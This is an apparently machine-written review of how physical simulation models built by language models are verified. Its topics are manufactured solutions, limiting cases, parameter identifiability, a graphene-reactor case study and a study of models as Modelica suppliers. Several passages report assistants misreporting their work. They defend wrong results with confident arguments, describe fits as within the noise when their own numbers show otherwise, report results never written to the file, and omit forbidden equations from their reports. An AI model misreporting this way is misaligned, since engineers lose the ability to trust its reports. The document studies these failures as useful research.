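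The tolerance also has to suit the amount of mesh refinement. *AI CFD Scientist* (Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) makes the mesh about 10% finer near walls and 5% finer elsewhere, and flags results that change by more than 5%. If the error falls with the square of the cell size, cells that are 10% smaller remove only 19% of it. A result could then change by just under 5% and still be about 20% wrong.

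### Problems with a known answer

To find a wrong term, an engineer can reverse the usual order and choose the solution first. Suppose the base motor's current is to rise as i = 10 t and its speed as w = 100 t, with t in seconds. Putting both into the voltage and torque equations gives the inputs that would produce them:

U = 15 t + 0.005 (in volts)

load torque = 0.49 t − 0.01 (in newton-metres)

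A correct script with these inputs must return 100 rad/s after one second. The Euler method is exact here because both solutions are straight lines, so any deviation comes from the script. The script returns 108 rad/s with the reversed friction sign and 99.1 rad/s with an inductance of 5 mH.

This form of code verification is called the method of manufactured solutions. Researchers normally choose a curved solution so they can also check that the error shrinks with refinement. *Development of Anisotropic Magnetized Viscosity for Magnetized Liner Inertial Fusion Simulations* (2026) applies this test to new code for the viscosity of a hot plasma. *MOOSEnger* (2026) uses ten such problems to test whether an agent can write correct input files for MOOSE.

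The method also works on an ordinary Python script, whose equations a program like the MooseBench verifier cannot easily read. But the inputs have to come from the specification, because a test derived from the script would share its errors.

*FEM-Bench* (2025) lists related tests for structural mechanics. In a patch test, for example, the program stretches a small block evenly, and the computed stress has to be the same everywhere.

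Limiting cases are quicker to set up. Without friction, the base motor must run at 24 / 0.05 = 480 rad/s and draw no current. With the rotor held still, the current must settle at 24 A. A script that omits the back-EMF passes the second test but fails the first, because its rotor never stops accelerating. A script with the reversed friction sign passes both, because neither test involves friction.

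Somasekharan and colleagues' system tested two pieces of code it had written by running each in a limiting case. The first implemented a formula for liquids whose viscosity depends on how fast they are sheared. With an exponent of 1, the formula must describe an ordinary liquid, and the simulated peak speed was within 0.5% of the exact value, 1.5 m/s. The second changed a standard turbulence formula. With the strength of the change set to zero, the maximum speed matched the original to four decimals. This shows that the added code does no harm when switched off, but does not test whether the change itself is correct.

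Changing a parameter can expose an error even if nobody knows the right answer. In a manuscript that the same system produced, two runs with supposedly different settings gave bit-for-bit identical results, probably because the new settings never reached the simulation.

### Balances and unfinished runs

A balance over the whole simulated region has to include what the region stores. In one of Oza and colleagues' simulations, 16% less gas left the channel than entered it. This difference was correct, because gas was building up behind a shock wave that was moving upstream. A test that required equal flows would have rejected the simulation. With the stored gas included, the largest mismatch was less than one part in ten billion. Oza and colleagues note that such a balance shows only that no mass is missing, and that the solution may still be inaccurate.

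A run can also stop before the flow has settled. After 1 ms, a simulated nozzle agreed with textbook theory to within 0.7%, but the mass flow through it was still uneven by 1.35%, well above the 0.1% limit. The system extended the run to 6 ms, and the settled solution differed from theory by up to 1.8%, more than the unsettled one had.

Averages can hide the same problem. In a simulation of air flowing past a cube, the average drag drifted by only 0.075% over the last quarter of the run. But the sideways force swung back and forth more than twice as strongly in the second half of that quarter as in the first. Oza and colleagues rejected the run for this reason, though they set the limit for the sideways force after seeing the data.

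### A newcomer simulates a graphene reactor

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) documents how a newcomer built a large physical model with the help of language models. The researcher had studied electrical engineering and could program a little, but had no training in fluid mechanics or heat transfer and had never used MOOSE. The task was to simulate the growth of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Argon, hydrogen and methane flow at low pressure through a tube 60 cm long. A furnace heats the middle of the tube to 1273 K, and the methane deposits carbon on copper foil.

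Two assistants wrote the input files, GPT-5.4 (later GPT-5.5) and Claude Opus 4.6. When the researcher asked for the whole simulation in a single prompt, neither ever produced a file that converged. The researcher then built the physical model in six stages and set a criterion for each one in advance:

| Stage | Criterion |
|---|---|
| 1. Temperature | 300 K at both ends, 1273 K in the heated zone |
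| 2. Methane transport | no change in methane without a reaction |
| 3. Gas flow | speed at the centre is twice the inlet speed, to within 1% |
| 4. Heat and flow together | the gas speeds up in line with its falling density |
| 5. Methane in the expanding gas | mass balance within 1%, and still no change in methane without a reaction |
| 6. Growth on the copper | coverage between 0 and 1, methane balance within 0.3%, and the Stage 5 result when the reaction is off |

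The researcher went through the stages twice with each assistant, once with only the geometry and process values and once with four additional instructions taken from the literature. The instructions reduced the prompts needed for Stage 6 from 23 to 2 with GPT and from 11 to 4 with Claude. But part of this reduction came from one instruction that gave the correct transport equation, which both assistants had got wrong without it.

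Chiang and He sorted the failures into eight categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Geometry | GPT left out the copper foil |
| Missing physics | Claude left out the hydrogen that etches carbon away |
| Wrong simulator object | both tried to give a density to a MOOSE object that accepts none |
| Form of the equation | GPT used an approximation for small temperature differences, although the gas heats up by 970 K |
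| Units and parameters | Claude entered the molar mass of carbon as 12 kg/mol instead of 0.012 |
| Numerical stability | the simulated coverage rose above 1 |
| Coupling | Claude's growth rate used the methane level at the inlet instead of the level at the foil |
| Confident misvalidation | both defended wrong results with physical arguments |

Some of these errors stop a simulation or make its results obviously absurd. The more dangerous ones produce what Chiang and He call a "false summit", a simulation that converges and looks plausible but contains the wrong physics.

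### Methane that vanished without a reaction

The first time the work seemed finished but wasn't, methane disappeared inside the furnace as if it were turning into graphene. Both assistants had used the wrong transport term when working without the instructions.

In a straight tube, the methane carried past each point is ρ u Y, where ρ is the density of the gas, u its speed and Y the mass fraction of methane. Without a reaction, and leaving diffusion aside, this amount must stay the same along the tube:

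d(ρ u Y)/dx = 0.

The total gas flow ρ u is also constant, so Y has to be constant too. The assistants used a term without the density, which is correct only for a gas that doesn't expand:

d(u Y)/dx = u dY/dx + Y du/dx = 0.

The second part, Y du/dx, should not be there. The gas expands and speeds up about fourfold as it enters the furnace, so du/dx is positive and the term removes methane. With u Y held constant, Y would drop to about a quarter of its inlet value. Where the gas cools again, the term puts the methane back. Y therefore dips in the heated zone, where a real reaction would also consume methane.

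The size of the dip varied. In one version, the methane fraction fell only from 0.002500 to 0.002483, but the drop was right at the copper foil. In another, it fell to 27% of the inlet value across much of the tube. Chiang and He attribute the second case to diffusion becoming dominant. That explanation seems incomplete, since diffusion alone would not create a dip in a uniform mixture.

Switching off the reaction exposes the error, because any remaining dip must be false. Stage 2 already included this test, but the gas was not yet expanding at that stage, so the wrong term caused no error. The test has to be repeated at every stage because the condition that triggers an error may appear only later. With the correct term, the methane at the inlet and outlet agreed to within 0.01% when the reaction was off.

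### One argument for three wrong versions

The second false summit appeared in Claude's version of Stage 6, even though Claude had the four instructions. The simulation tracks the coverage θ, the share of the copper that graphene covers. Carbon can settle only on bare copper, so the deposition rate must contain the factor (1 − θ), which slows growth as the foil fills up.

Claude's first version lacked this factor and hydrogen etching. The second had a reaction boundary that had no effect, a fixed methane level and a unit error. The third had an inverted term in the gas density formula, and its coverage reached 0.985 after half a second. The simulation converged, the coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and the mass balance was nearly perfect.

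Each time, Claude defended the result with the Damköhler number, which compares how fast a reaction runs with how fast the gas delivers fresh material. In this reactor the number is far below 1, so the reaction should barely reduce the methane. When the researcher questioned the fast growth, Claude expanded the argument, and after a third prompt it reached the same conclusion in a different way.

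The argument is correct but doesn't address the problem. Even in the corrected simulation, the methane fraction varies by only about 0.01%. The gas can therefore look much the same whether the reaction runs far too fast, at the right rate or not at all. GPT used the same argument to defend simulations in which an error had almost eliminated the reaction.

A short calculation would have tested the growth rate directly. A full layer of graphene needs 6.3e-5 mol of carbon per square metre. In the corrected simulation, the copper takes up 1.11e-8 kg of methane per square metre and second. With a molar mass of 0.016 kg/mol, that is 6.9e-7 mol, and each molecule of methane brings one carbon atom. The time to fill the surface is then roughly

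6.3e-5 / 6.9e-7 = 91 s.

Saturation within half a second is about 200 times too fast. Leaving out (1 − θ) cannot explain this, because without that factor coverage would keep growing at its initial rate and still take about 91 seconds to saturate. The factor of 200 is uncertain, because Chiang and He also quote a combined growth and etching rate of 5.74e-4 per second, which implies a timescale of almost half an hour.

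They recommend doing this calculation before looking at the simulated coverage, and checking the equations term by term if the two differ by more than a factor of ten.

### An inlet velocity four times too high

In Stage 3, GPT set the speed of the gas at the inlet to 14.6 m/s. The correct value follows from the process settings. The gases enter at 100.5 sccm, or standard cubic centimetres per minute, which is the volume they would fill at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure. This is 1.675e-6 m³/s. At 106.6 Pa and 300 K, the same gas fills

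1.675e-6 × (101,325 / 106.6) × (300 / 273.15) = 1.749e-3 m³/s.

The tube has an inner diameter of 2.54 cm, so its cross-section is 5.067e-4 m². Dividing the volume flow by the cross-section gives a velocity of 3.45 m/s.

GPT's value is 4.23 times too high, which is close to the ratio of the furnace temperature to the inlet temperature (1273 / 300 = 4.24). GPT may therefore have used the furnace temperature instead of the inlet temperature. Chiang and He don't give a cause, so this is an inference from the numbers. If it is right, 14.6 m/s is the speed of the hot gas in the middle of the tube.

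The criterion for Stage 3 could not catch the error because it tested the shape of the flow and not its size. In a long round tube, slow and smooth flow is twice as fast at the centre as on average. An inlet speed of 3.45 m/s gives 6.9 m/s at the centre, and 14.6 m/s gives 29.2 m/s. Both ratios are 2. (In the flat two-dimensional geometry of the final simulation, the correct ratio would be 1.5, so the criterion suited only the early attempts with a round tube.)

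Any criterion with an absolute value would have worked. The researcher could have required 6.9 m/s at the centre, or converted the simulated flow back into process units. At 14.6 m/s the tube carries 425 sccm, but the gas supply delivers 100.5 sccm.

Chiang and He call an error like this "silent drift", because a wrong value passes unnoticed from one stage to the next. They report that this error lasted through thirteen prompts. Judging by their other figures, the number was probably more than twenty, since Stage 4 alone took five prompts and the error was found at the sixteenth prompt of Stage 6.

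### One operator and one reactor

The study shows that these failures can happen and how they escape notice, but not how often they happen. One person worked with both assistants on one reactor, may have learned from each attempt, and also classified the failures. GPT's version changed partway through, and newer language models have since replaced both assistants. Chiang and He's advice to check GPT's numbers and Claude's equations is therefore based on very few cases, and both assistants made both kinds of error.

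Nobody has validated the final simulation either. Its growth constants are estimates that haven't been fitted to measured growth in this reactor, so "200 times too fast" is a comparison between one simulation and a calculation from estimates. The wrong transport term and the wrong inlet velocity don't depend on those estimates, and anyone can confirm both errors by hand.

### Language models that look at the output

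A newcomer who cannot judge a simulation might ask a second language model to look at images from it. Shende and Camburn (2026) built such a system in *Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation*. It runs the generated code, captures eight frames of the animation, and has Claude Sonnet 4.5 check them against a list of criteria, such as whether a wave moves smoothly from left to right. If the frames fail the check, the system revises the code.

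In a preliminary test, six of seven simulations reached the target score. But the scores came from the same visual check that had guided the revisions, so they don't independently show that the physics was right. The check also marked down a correct simulation of a chemical reaction because its energy didn't stay constant, even though the system loses energy, and at first described a slowly changing flow as "static".

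Somasekharan and colleagues tested visual review more strictly by planting errors in finished flow simulations. Their reviewer, GPT-5.5, found 14 of the 16 errors. It caught all the missing outputs, implausible magnitudes and corrupted result files, but only two of the four runs that had been cut short. A single picture of an unfinished flow can look complete. In Oza and colleagues' cube simulation, pictures of the sideways motion at four different times looked almost the same, even though the sideways force kept growing.

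The same reviewer flagged a calculation as faulty in an ordinary task. The system had simulated the flow behind a step with four turbulence formulas and calculated where the flow reattaches to the wall. The distances were negative, and three of the four were identical. After the reviewer flagged the problem, the system did not rank the formulas.

Measurements test conservation laws better than video does, because a smooth video doesn't show how much momentum has been lost. In *PhysCodeBench*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write simulations of objects such as falling blocks and splashing water, then read positions and speeds directly from the simulator. Among the runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that produced a trajectory, only 35.3% of the checks on momentum and energy passed. A score based on whether the code ran and the video looked good ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly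 above a smaller language model that Xie and colleagues had trained for the task, but the smaller model met more of the physical conditions that experts had written (28.9% against 23.8%). The language models in this comparison that were not trained for the task are old, but the reason for measuring still holds.

A language model can accept a faulty simulation record even when its prompt includes the faulty entry. Oza and colleagues altered single entries in the records of an accepted simulation, for instance by marking the solver as not completed, and asked Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite for a verdict. The prompt included the altered entry for 13 of the faulty records, and the model accepted 12 of these in all three repetitions, usually because the run had reached its planned end time. When the prompt also included the results of the fixed tests, the model accepted none.

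The two prompts differed in other ways, so the test results may not explain the whole improvement. The language model was also small and fast, and a stronger one might read the records more accurately. But a fixed rule that used no language model also rejected every planted fault, so the verdict did not require one. Fixed tests can also be wrong. One treated a routine start-up message as a fatal error and rejected a healthy run until somebody corrected the test.

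### When self-review helps

The easiest check is to ask the language model to review its own answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* with five language models, which received no outside information between their first and second answers. The benefit depended on the task.

The benefit of a second pass was largest for logic puzzles in which the language model must choose true or false for each variable so that a long formula holds. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. The second pass removed 66% of the errors on average and made a correct answer wrong in at most 2.1% of the puzzles. On difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 11% of its answers but changed 8.5% from right to wrong, so its score rose only from 11% to 13.5%.

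Stav and colleagues did not test code, but the distinction also applies to physical models. Checking whether the power balance holds at the steady speed is like solving the logic puzzle, because the language model can insert the numbers and see whether they add up. It cannot check the inductance this way, because nothing in the script contradicts 5 mH. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes in a review of such methods that a language model's own criticism cannot supply information that the language model lacks. That may be why self-review changed so little in the MooseBench repair experiment, where Song and colleagues gave the language models no new information about the request.

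Finding the error is often the difficult part. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) cites a study in which language models failed to locate mistakes that they could correct once somebody pointed them out. A failed limiting case helps locate the error. If the motor script gives the right current with the rotor held still but the wrong speed without friction, the language model can look for the fault in the terms that involve motion.

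Language models can also miss errors because the text appears to be their own. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports on an experiment with 14 open language models that didn't reason step by step before answering. On average, they missed 64.5% of errors in their own text that they could correct when the same errors were presented as somebody else's. The paper therefore proposes reviewing the work in a new session, where the language model is given only the finished version. In the graphene study, a new session would have included Claude's growth equation but not Claude's earlier defence of it. Claude might then have found the missing factor (1 − θ), but it would still have needed the 91 seconds, or some other outside number, to recognise that the growth was too fast.

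## Models that fit the measurements and violate physics

Measurements of the device itself are the most direct outside check on a physical model. But different parameter values, and even different equations, can produce the same curves. Most engineers will start to trust a simulated motor that draws the measured current and turns at the measured speed, even though this fit leaves part of the physical model undecided. A language model can fill that part with errors that none of the measurements contradict.

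### Parameters that the measurements cannot separate

Suppose a worn base motor runs at 444.4 rad/s at 24 V instead of 461.5. A doubled resistance would explain this, and so would a doubled friction coefficient, because the steady speed

w = U / (R b / k + k)

depends on R and b only through their product. Measuring the speed at other voltages doesn't help, as both explanations predict 222.2 rad/s at 12 V. The current does separate them. It equals b w / k, which is 0.889 A with the doubled resistance and 1.778 A with the doubled friction.

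A parameter is identifiable if the available measurements determine its value uniquely. With only a tachometer and the load fixed at zero, R and b can't be identified separately, however accurate the tachometer is. Adding an ammeter makes both identifiable if k is known. Sometimes a parameter is identifiable in principle but not in practice. Under a load of 0.01 N m, the two worn motors would run at 437.0 and 440.7 rad/s, and a tachometer accurate to 1% could be too imprecise to show the difference.

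A program can search for such confusions before any measurements are taken. It changes each parameter slightly, records how every quantity to be measured responds, and tests whether changes to other parameters can produce the same effect. In the earlier sensitivity table, a 10% increase in either R or b lowers the steady speed by 0.4%, so measuring only that speed can't distinguish them. Measuring the current can, because the same increase in R lowers it by 0.4%, while the increase in b raises it by 9.6%.

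*LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) builds this test into a research agent. A language model proposes equations and experiments, and an ordinary program works out whether the data are sufficient, whether another experiment of the same kind would help, or whether only a different kind would. In one example, the blood concentration of a drug taken as a tablet depends on the share of the drug that reaches the blood divided by the volume it spreads through. Sampling the blood four times as often, or for three days instead of one, never separates these two numbers. Injecting the drug into a vein does, because the whole dose reaches the blood.

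Such cases may be uncommon when the data are rich. Shetty and Braga-Neto tested 62 standard systems with free constants, and 60 were identifiable from a single recording. But that recording contained every variable and its rate of change, without noise, and few real devices have enough sensors to measure all of these.

### Sixteen language models as suppliers

Engineering companies often buy physical models from outside suppliers. The client provides a description of the device and some measurements, the supplier returns a physical model with a report, and the client accepts the model if it reproduces the measurements closely enough. Frochte and Schmidt (2026), in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, gave the supplier's job to sixteen language models. Each worked inside a standard coding agent with access to a Modelica simulator and had to choose the physical model's structure,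 write its own program to fit the parameters, and decide when the result was good enough.

| Device | What the description left open | Measured quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | that there is a damper | position, speed |
| Sled on a spring | that there is friction | position |
| DC motor with a flywheel | the inductance, which hardly affects the samples | current, speed |
| Battery, motor, gear and brake (the drive train) | why the speed slowly falls during long runs | battery current, output speed |
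| Switching magnet | most of the inner dimensions | position, speed, current |

For the first four devices, Frochte and Schmidt simulated the measurements and added random noise, so they knew the true equations and values. The magnet was a real one, measured in a laboratory.

The language models had to assemble each physical model from the parts in Modelica's standard library, such as springs, resistors and gears. They were not allowed to fit a free curve or write their own physics equations. Library parts conserve energy by construction, and their parameters usually correspond to something on the device, so an engineer can change the mass or swap the gear.

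Frochte and Schmidt graded each delivery on several points separately:

- **Components:** the file compiles and uses only permitted parts.
- **Parameters:** the fitted values lie close to the true ones, mostly within 1 to 5%.
- **Behaviour:** the simulated curves match the measured ones.
- **Power balance:** the motor delivers as much mechanical power as the electrical power it converts.
- **Reading:** an expert judges whether the physical model could be reused for a modified device. This was done only for seven models of the magnet.

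They also compared each file with the language model's report on it. A run counted as solved if it passed on components and behaviour, whatever the other results were.

### How close is close enough

For each measured quantity, the behaviour test divides the typical difference between simulation and measurement (the root mean square) by the typical size of the noise, σ. If the physical model is exactly right, only noise is left and the ratio is about 1. If it also has a systematic error e that is unrelated to the noise, the squares add up:

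ratio² = (σ² + e²) / σ².

Frochte and Schmidt accepted a physical model if its systematic error was no larger than the measurement noise. When the two are equal, the ratio of the typical difference between model and measurements to the noise is √2, or about 1.41. The battery current had a noise of 0.5 A, so a model with a typical difference of up to 0.71 A passed. A ratio of 1.03 corresponds to a systematic error of about 0.12 A, a quarter of the noise.

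The exact threshold made little difference. Between 79 and 82 of the runs that used permitted components would have passed at any value from 1.3 to 1.6.

### The motor that created energy

One physical model of the drive train easily passed the behaviour test but violated conservation of energy. Qwen3.8, a language model small enough to run on a company's own computers, had fitted it to three experiments. The physical model's ratio was at most 1.03 on those three and on a fourth kept for validation, and it also passed on five experiments that no language model had seen. But over a 20-second run, its motor took in 31.4 kJ of electrical energy and delivered 59.2 kJ of mechanical energy.

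The back-EMF constant and the torque constant must be equal, so the Modelica library has a part that uses one number for both. Qwen3.8 instead rebuilt this part from a voltage source, a torque source and two multipliers, and fitted the multipliers separately. The back-EMF constant kₑ came out at 0.614 and the torque constant kₜ at 1.158, while the true value of both was 1.15.

To see why the measurements didn't expose this, take the voltage equation with its own constant:

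L di/dt = U − R i − kₑ w.

Multiplying every term by the same number s gives

(s L) di/dt = s U − (s R) i − (s kₑ) w.

Any current and speed that satisfy the first equation also satisfy the second. The torque kₜ i is also unchanged, so the rotor moves as before. A motor with half the voltage, resistance, inductance and back-EMF constant therefore produces the same current and speed curves as the original in every experiment. In Qwen3.8's version, all four values were too low by a factor of about 1.87.

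The base motor shows the same effect. With a 12 V supply, a resistance of 0.5 ohm, an inductance of 0.25 mH and a back-EMF constant of 0.025, but the original torque constant of 0.05, it still settles at 12 / (0.001 + 0.025) = 461.5 rad/s and 0.923 A. It then draws 11.1 W from the supply while friction alone dissipates 21.3 W.

More recordings of current and speed cannot reveal the error, since s has no effect on either. A voltmeter on the battery would have revealed it, but the drive train's measurements didn't include the voltage. The power balance needs no further measurement. The electrical power that the motor converts is kₑ w i and the mechanical power is kₜ i w, so their ratio is

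kₜ / kₑ = 1.158 / 0.614 = 1.89,

when it should be 1. Requiring one constant instead of two removes the freedom completely, because then only s = 1 is possible.

This physical model also broke the rule on components, because Qwen3.8 had written its own equation for the battery's charge. Frochte and Schmidt replaced that equation with a library part, which left the behaviour unchanged. The physical model then met all the conditions for a solved run but still created energy. In its report, Qwen3.8 had called the battery equation admissible and written that the data required the two different constants. A single constant would have fit the data equally well.

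This fault appeared in one of the 68 physical models that included a motor and could be simulated. Of these, 64 used the library part and could not have the fault. Qwen3.8 had rebuilt the part in the other four, but three of those used one shared constant and so avoided the fault too. The single case shows that a near-perfect fit can violate conservation of energy, but it gives little idea of how often this happens with other devices.

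### Where the other runs failed

Two of the sixteen language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, solved all four simulated tasks in every run. Seven never matched any device to within the noise threshold, and Frochte and Schmidt stopped testing them after three tasks. The other nine, including the two best, made 138 runs on the simulated devices:

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Solved | 80 |
| Forbidden parts, or no usable file | 11 |
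| File without the fitted values | 2 |
| Fit above the threshold on the data used for fitting | 39 |
| Good fit, but above the threshold on the validation experiment | 6 |

In 74 of the 80 solved runs, the parameters were also close to the true values. In the other six, a listed quantity had no counterpart in the physical model, so the comparison was impossible.

In the largest group of failures, 39 of 58, the language models had enough information to detect the problem. The task stated the noise, and they had calculated their own errors, which were typically 3.6 times as large. All 39 came from language models that had matched another device to within the threshold. In 23 cases, the language model reported the excess error or a limitation of the structure but delivered the file anyway. In ten, it described the fit as close to the noise, although its own numbers contradicted this.

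In many of these runs, the language models mistakenly connected the force samples with straight lines. The force on the mass or the sled was switched on and off abruptly, but the models received only one sample every 0.05 seconds, so the straight lines turned each jump into a ramp and delayed it. The fitting program then distorted the values for the mass, the spring and the friction to compensate for the delay. Eight runs by three language models estimated the mass on the spring 1.04 to 1.06% too low. The validation experiment drove the mass near its natural frequency, where small errors grow, and the ratio there was about 12.

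An engineer who compared those eight answers might have taken their agreement as confirmation. Zou and Liu had found similar shared errors in estimates from memory, but here the errors arose because the runs handled the data in the same way. For the mass and the sled, 17 of the 22 runs that delivered a poor fit connected the samples with straight lines, while none of the 38 solved runs did.

The reports were unreliable in other ways too. In one run, the language model Hy4 reported a fit within 0.1% of every true value but never copied the result into the file, which still held the starting guesses and had an error 750 times the noise. Six files for the drive train, including the one that created energy, matched the measurements but contained forbidden battery equations, which no report mentioned.

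The original task text didn't specify how close a fit had to be. Frochte and Schmidt repeated three combinations that had often failed, using two revised versions of the text. One stated the limit of √2 times the noise. The other also told the language model to compare its errors with the limit, repair the physical model if necessary, and report any remaining shortfall.

| Language model and device | Original text | Limit stated | Limit and instruction to repair |
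|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, mass on a spring | 0 of 3 solved | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, sled | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8, sled | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In total, 13 of 24 runs with a stated limit solved the task, compared with none of the nine runs without one. Stating the limit takes one sentence, so clients should do it. But the limit didn't identify the error for the language models. Claude Sonnet 5 still failed on the sled in seven of eight runs, and in every successful run the language model had found a better way to reconstruct the force. The improvement may also be smaller for combinations that fail less often, since the researchers chose these three for their failures.

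### Two friction laws that both passed

Friction in the simulated drive train grows in proportion to speed. Some language models instead used a constant friction torque of about 17.4 N m, and their physical models also passed. During the experiments, the output speed stayed within 15% of its average once the motor had started. The true friction torque therefore varied only between about 14 and 17 N m, while the brake applied 50 to 600 N m.

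When Frochte and Schmidt fitted both laws in the same way, both had errors within 1.03 times the noise. Dividing each error by the noise, squaring it and adding up the results gave a sum about 300 higher for the constant torque, which is strong statistical evidence for the true law. But the sum covers about 14,000 data points, so the average squared error rises by only 2% and the ratio of error to noise by 1%, far too little to cross a threshold of 1.414.

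A client can therefore learn more by comparing two candidate physical models with each other than by testing each against a limit. On a real device, though, small effects that neither model includes could easily outweigh a 1% difference.

The choice of law matters when the speed changes a lot. At half the speed, the true friction torque is half as large, while the torque in the constant-friction law stays the same. Doubling the largest brake load wasn't enough to distinguish the two laws. That took a load that nearly stopped the drive, at about four times the current. An engineer who plans to use the physical model at low speeds has to take measurements there too.

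### Tests on altered devices

Another way to test a physical model is to change the device. Suppose two connected parts always move together and only one of them rubs. The motion doesn't show which one, so a language model can put the friction on either. If the manufacturer then redesigns one part, the predicted motion of the new device depends on which part was given the friction.

Frochte and Schmidt built altered versions of the first three devices by raising one parameter by half, for example the mass from 2 to 3 kg. For each run that had passed the behaviour test, they made the same change in the delivered physical model and compared the results. They also added some black-box models for comparison, which are general formulas or neural networks fitted to the measurements, without parts that correspond to the device. The table gives the worst ratio of error to noise.

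| Device and type of model | Fitting data | Validation | Altered device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring, library parts | 1.02 | 1.02–1.24 | 1.05–1.11 |
| Mass on a spring, linear black box | 1.02 | 1.15 | 274–387 |
| Sled, library parts | 1.01 | 1.03–1.23 | 1.01–4.9 |
| Sled, black box with a neural network | 12–22 | 178–216 | 473–1474 |
| DC motor, library parts | 1.06–1.07 | 1.02–1.27 | 1.06–1.17 |
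| DC motor, linear black box of order 4 | 1.06 | 1.17 | 206–207 |

The mass on the spring shows why a black box can fit perfectly and then fail by a factor of hundreds. With a mass of 2 kg, a spring of 8 N/m and a damper of 0.8 N s/m, the true equation is

acceleration = 0.5 × force − 4 × position − 0.4 × speed.

A linear black-box model can be fitted to the data to obtain these three coefficients. With a mass of 3 kg, they become 0.333, 2.67 and 0.267. In the model built from library parts, an engineer changes only the mass, and all three coefficients change accordingly. The black box has no mass parameter, so Frochte and Schmidt left it as it was, and it kept predicting the old device's behavior.

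This comparison puts the black boxes at a disadvantage, because only the other models were given the new value. The black box can be updated too if somebody works out from the coefficient 0.5 that the mass is 1 / 0.5 = 2 kg, and recovers the spring and damper values in the same way. Its ratios on the altered devices then fall to 1.13 and 1.07. But this requires finding the physical structure, and it worked because the black box had exactly as many coefficients as the device had parameters.

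All 39 accepted models of the mass and the motor passed when tested on the altered devices, but only 6 of 19 models of the sled did. Most of the others narrowly failed in one experiment. The sled measurements used only three levels of force, which did not fully determine the friction law, so a physical model with the right parts could still have the wrong law.

The motor test had a similar weakness. The motor's current settles in half a millisecond, as in the base motor, but the samples were 50 milliseconds apart, so models with the wrong inductance still fitted well. Their errors showed when the researchers tripled the voltage. With half the true inductance, the ratio rose to 6.3.

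### A real magnet

The magnet had no known correct answer. A bounce of its moving part can slightly shift a switching moment without making the physical model less useful. Frochte and Schmidt therefore replaced the noise threshold with nine features, such as closing times and peak speeds, each with a tolerance. In 14 of 35 runs, the file used permitted parts and matched all nine features within tolerance.

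The engineer who had built the magnet then examined seven of the files without knowing which language model had written each one. Two behaved so similarly that the engineer couldn't rank them. One, by Claude Opus 5, represented the yoke, poles and gaps with realistic dimensions, such as an inner pole radius of 5.35 mm, compared with 4.9 mm in the real magnet. The other, by Kimi K3, left out the outer pole and counted one small air gap twice. The engineer would adapt the first file to a magnet of a different shape but would refit the second from scratch.

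Better descriptions improved the results. When the engineer supplied a scaled drawing, four of five Claude Opus 5 runs got the pole radius right to within 1%, although the radius was not written anywhere. Qwen3.8 produced no usable physical model of the magnet from the short description. With a full briefing, it produced one in all five runs, though each model missed at least two of the nine features.

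### What the successes show

These results contradict the broad claim that language models cannot build valid physical models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol inferred a damper and a friction force that the descriptions had left out, and in most solved runs they also got the parameters right. They relied on a fitting program to estimate the numbers and a simulator to calculate the curves, but they wrote the fitting program themselves, chose the structure and decided when to revise it. This outcome is evidence against the argument that a language model should never decide whether one quantity influences another.

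However, the tasks were favourable to the language models. The first four devices resemble textbook examples, so the models could draw on many similar cases in their training data. Frochte and Schmidt also generated the measurements almost entirely from parts in the same library that the language models had to use, so a nearly perfect answer was always available. This is not true of a real machine with worn bearings. All five devices were mechanical, electrical or magnetic, and none involved flow or heat.

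Most combinations of language model and device had only three to five runs. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%. Only one expert judged the magnets. On the other hand, each run was a single attempt without feedback, whereas a real client would send a poor fit back.

Fitting a model to a device on request and noticing that something is odd also require different abilities. Yang and colleagues gave language models no task in the simulated room with altered physics, and only GPT-6-Astra made any discoveries. Gemini-3.7-Flash saw a ball start moving while the model was holding another one, but carried on with its planned tests. GPT-6-Astra did no better when allowed 500 turns instead of 100, because it stopped after about 40 either way. Stopping too early was also the main failure in the Modelica study. GPT-6-Astra's discovery rate was 16.7%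 when it could build instruments and 4.8% when it could not.

### Other ways to fit proposed equations

Most systems for finding equations divide the work in a similar way. *SymbolicLM* (Yao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM-SR, a 2025 system in which a language model writes candidate equations as programs. An evolutionary search then varies the candidates, and a numerical program fits their constants. Such systems usually receive a fixed set of data and no library of physical parts.

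When the data are fixed, a wrong equation often fits them best. *LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 63 known systems, using one short recording of each. When GPT-4o-mini proposed complete equations and revised them, the typical error on that recording was about 2 × 10⁻⁸. But it never found an equation of the correct form, and when the systems started from a new point, the error rose to 3.45, on a scale where useful predictions are far below 1.

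In the researchers' own system, the language model only suggests which mathematical operations to try, such as sines or products. A conventional program fits several equations, and the system then requests a recording from the starting point where their predictions differ most. This raised the share of equations with the correct form to 70.8%. Applying the same principle to the worn base motor would mean testing it under load, because the model with doubled resistance and the one with doubled friction predict the same speed without a load.

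Only part of this result is due to the language model. A version of the conventional program that also chose its own experiments reached 62.3% without a language model. In a smaller test on 30 systems, the full system found 26 correct forms. It found 23 without the language model and 23 when it chose the experiments at random. The score doesn't depend on the values of the constants, so a motor model with the wrong resistance would count as correct.

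Choosing experiments by disagreement also can't rule out the energy-creating motor model, because it predicts the same current and speed as the correct model in every experiment. Shetty and Braga-Neto confirmed this limitation for a simple electrical circuit with three constants, whose data determine only two combinations of those constants. No selection rule they tried could separate the constants, and each rule would have used one experiment per round in the attempt.

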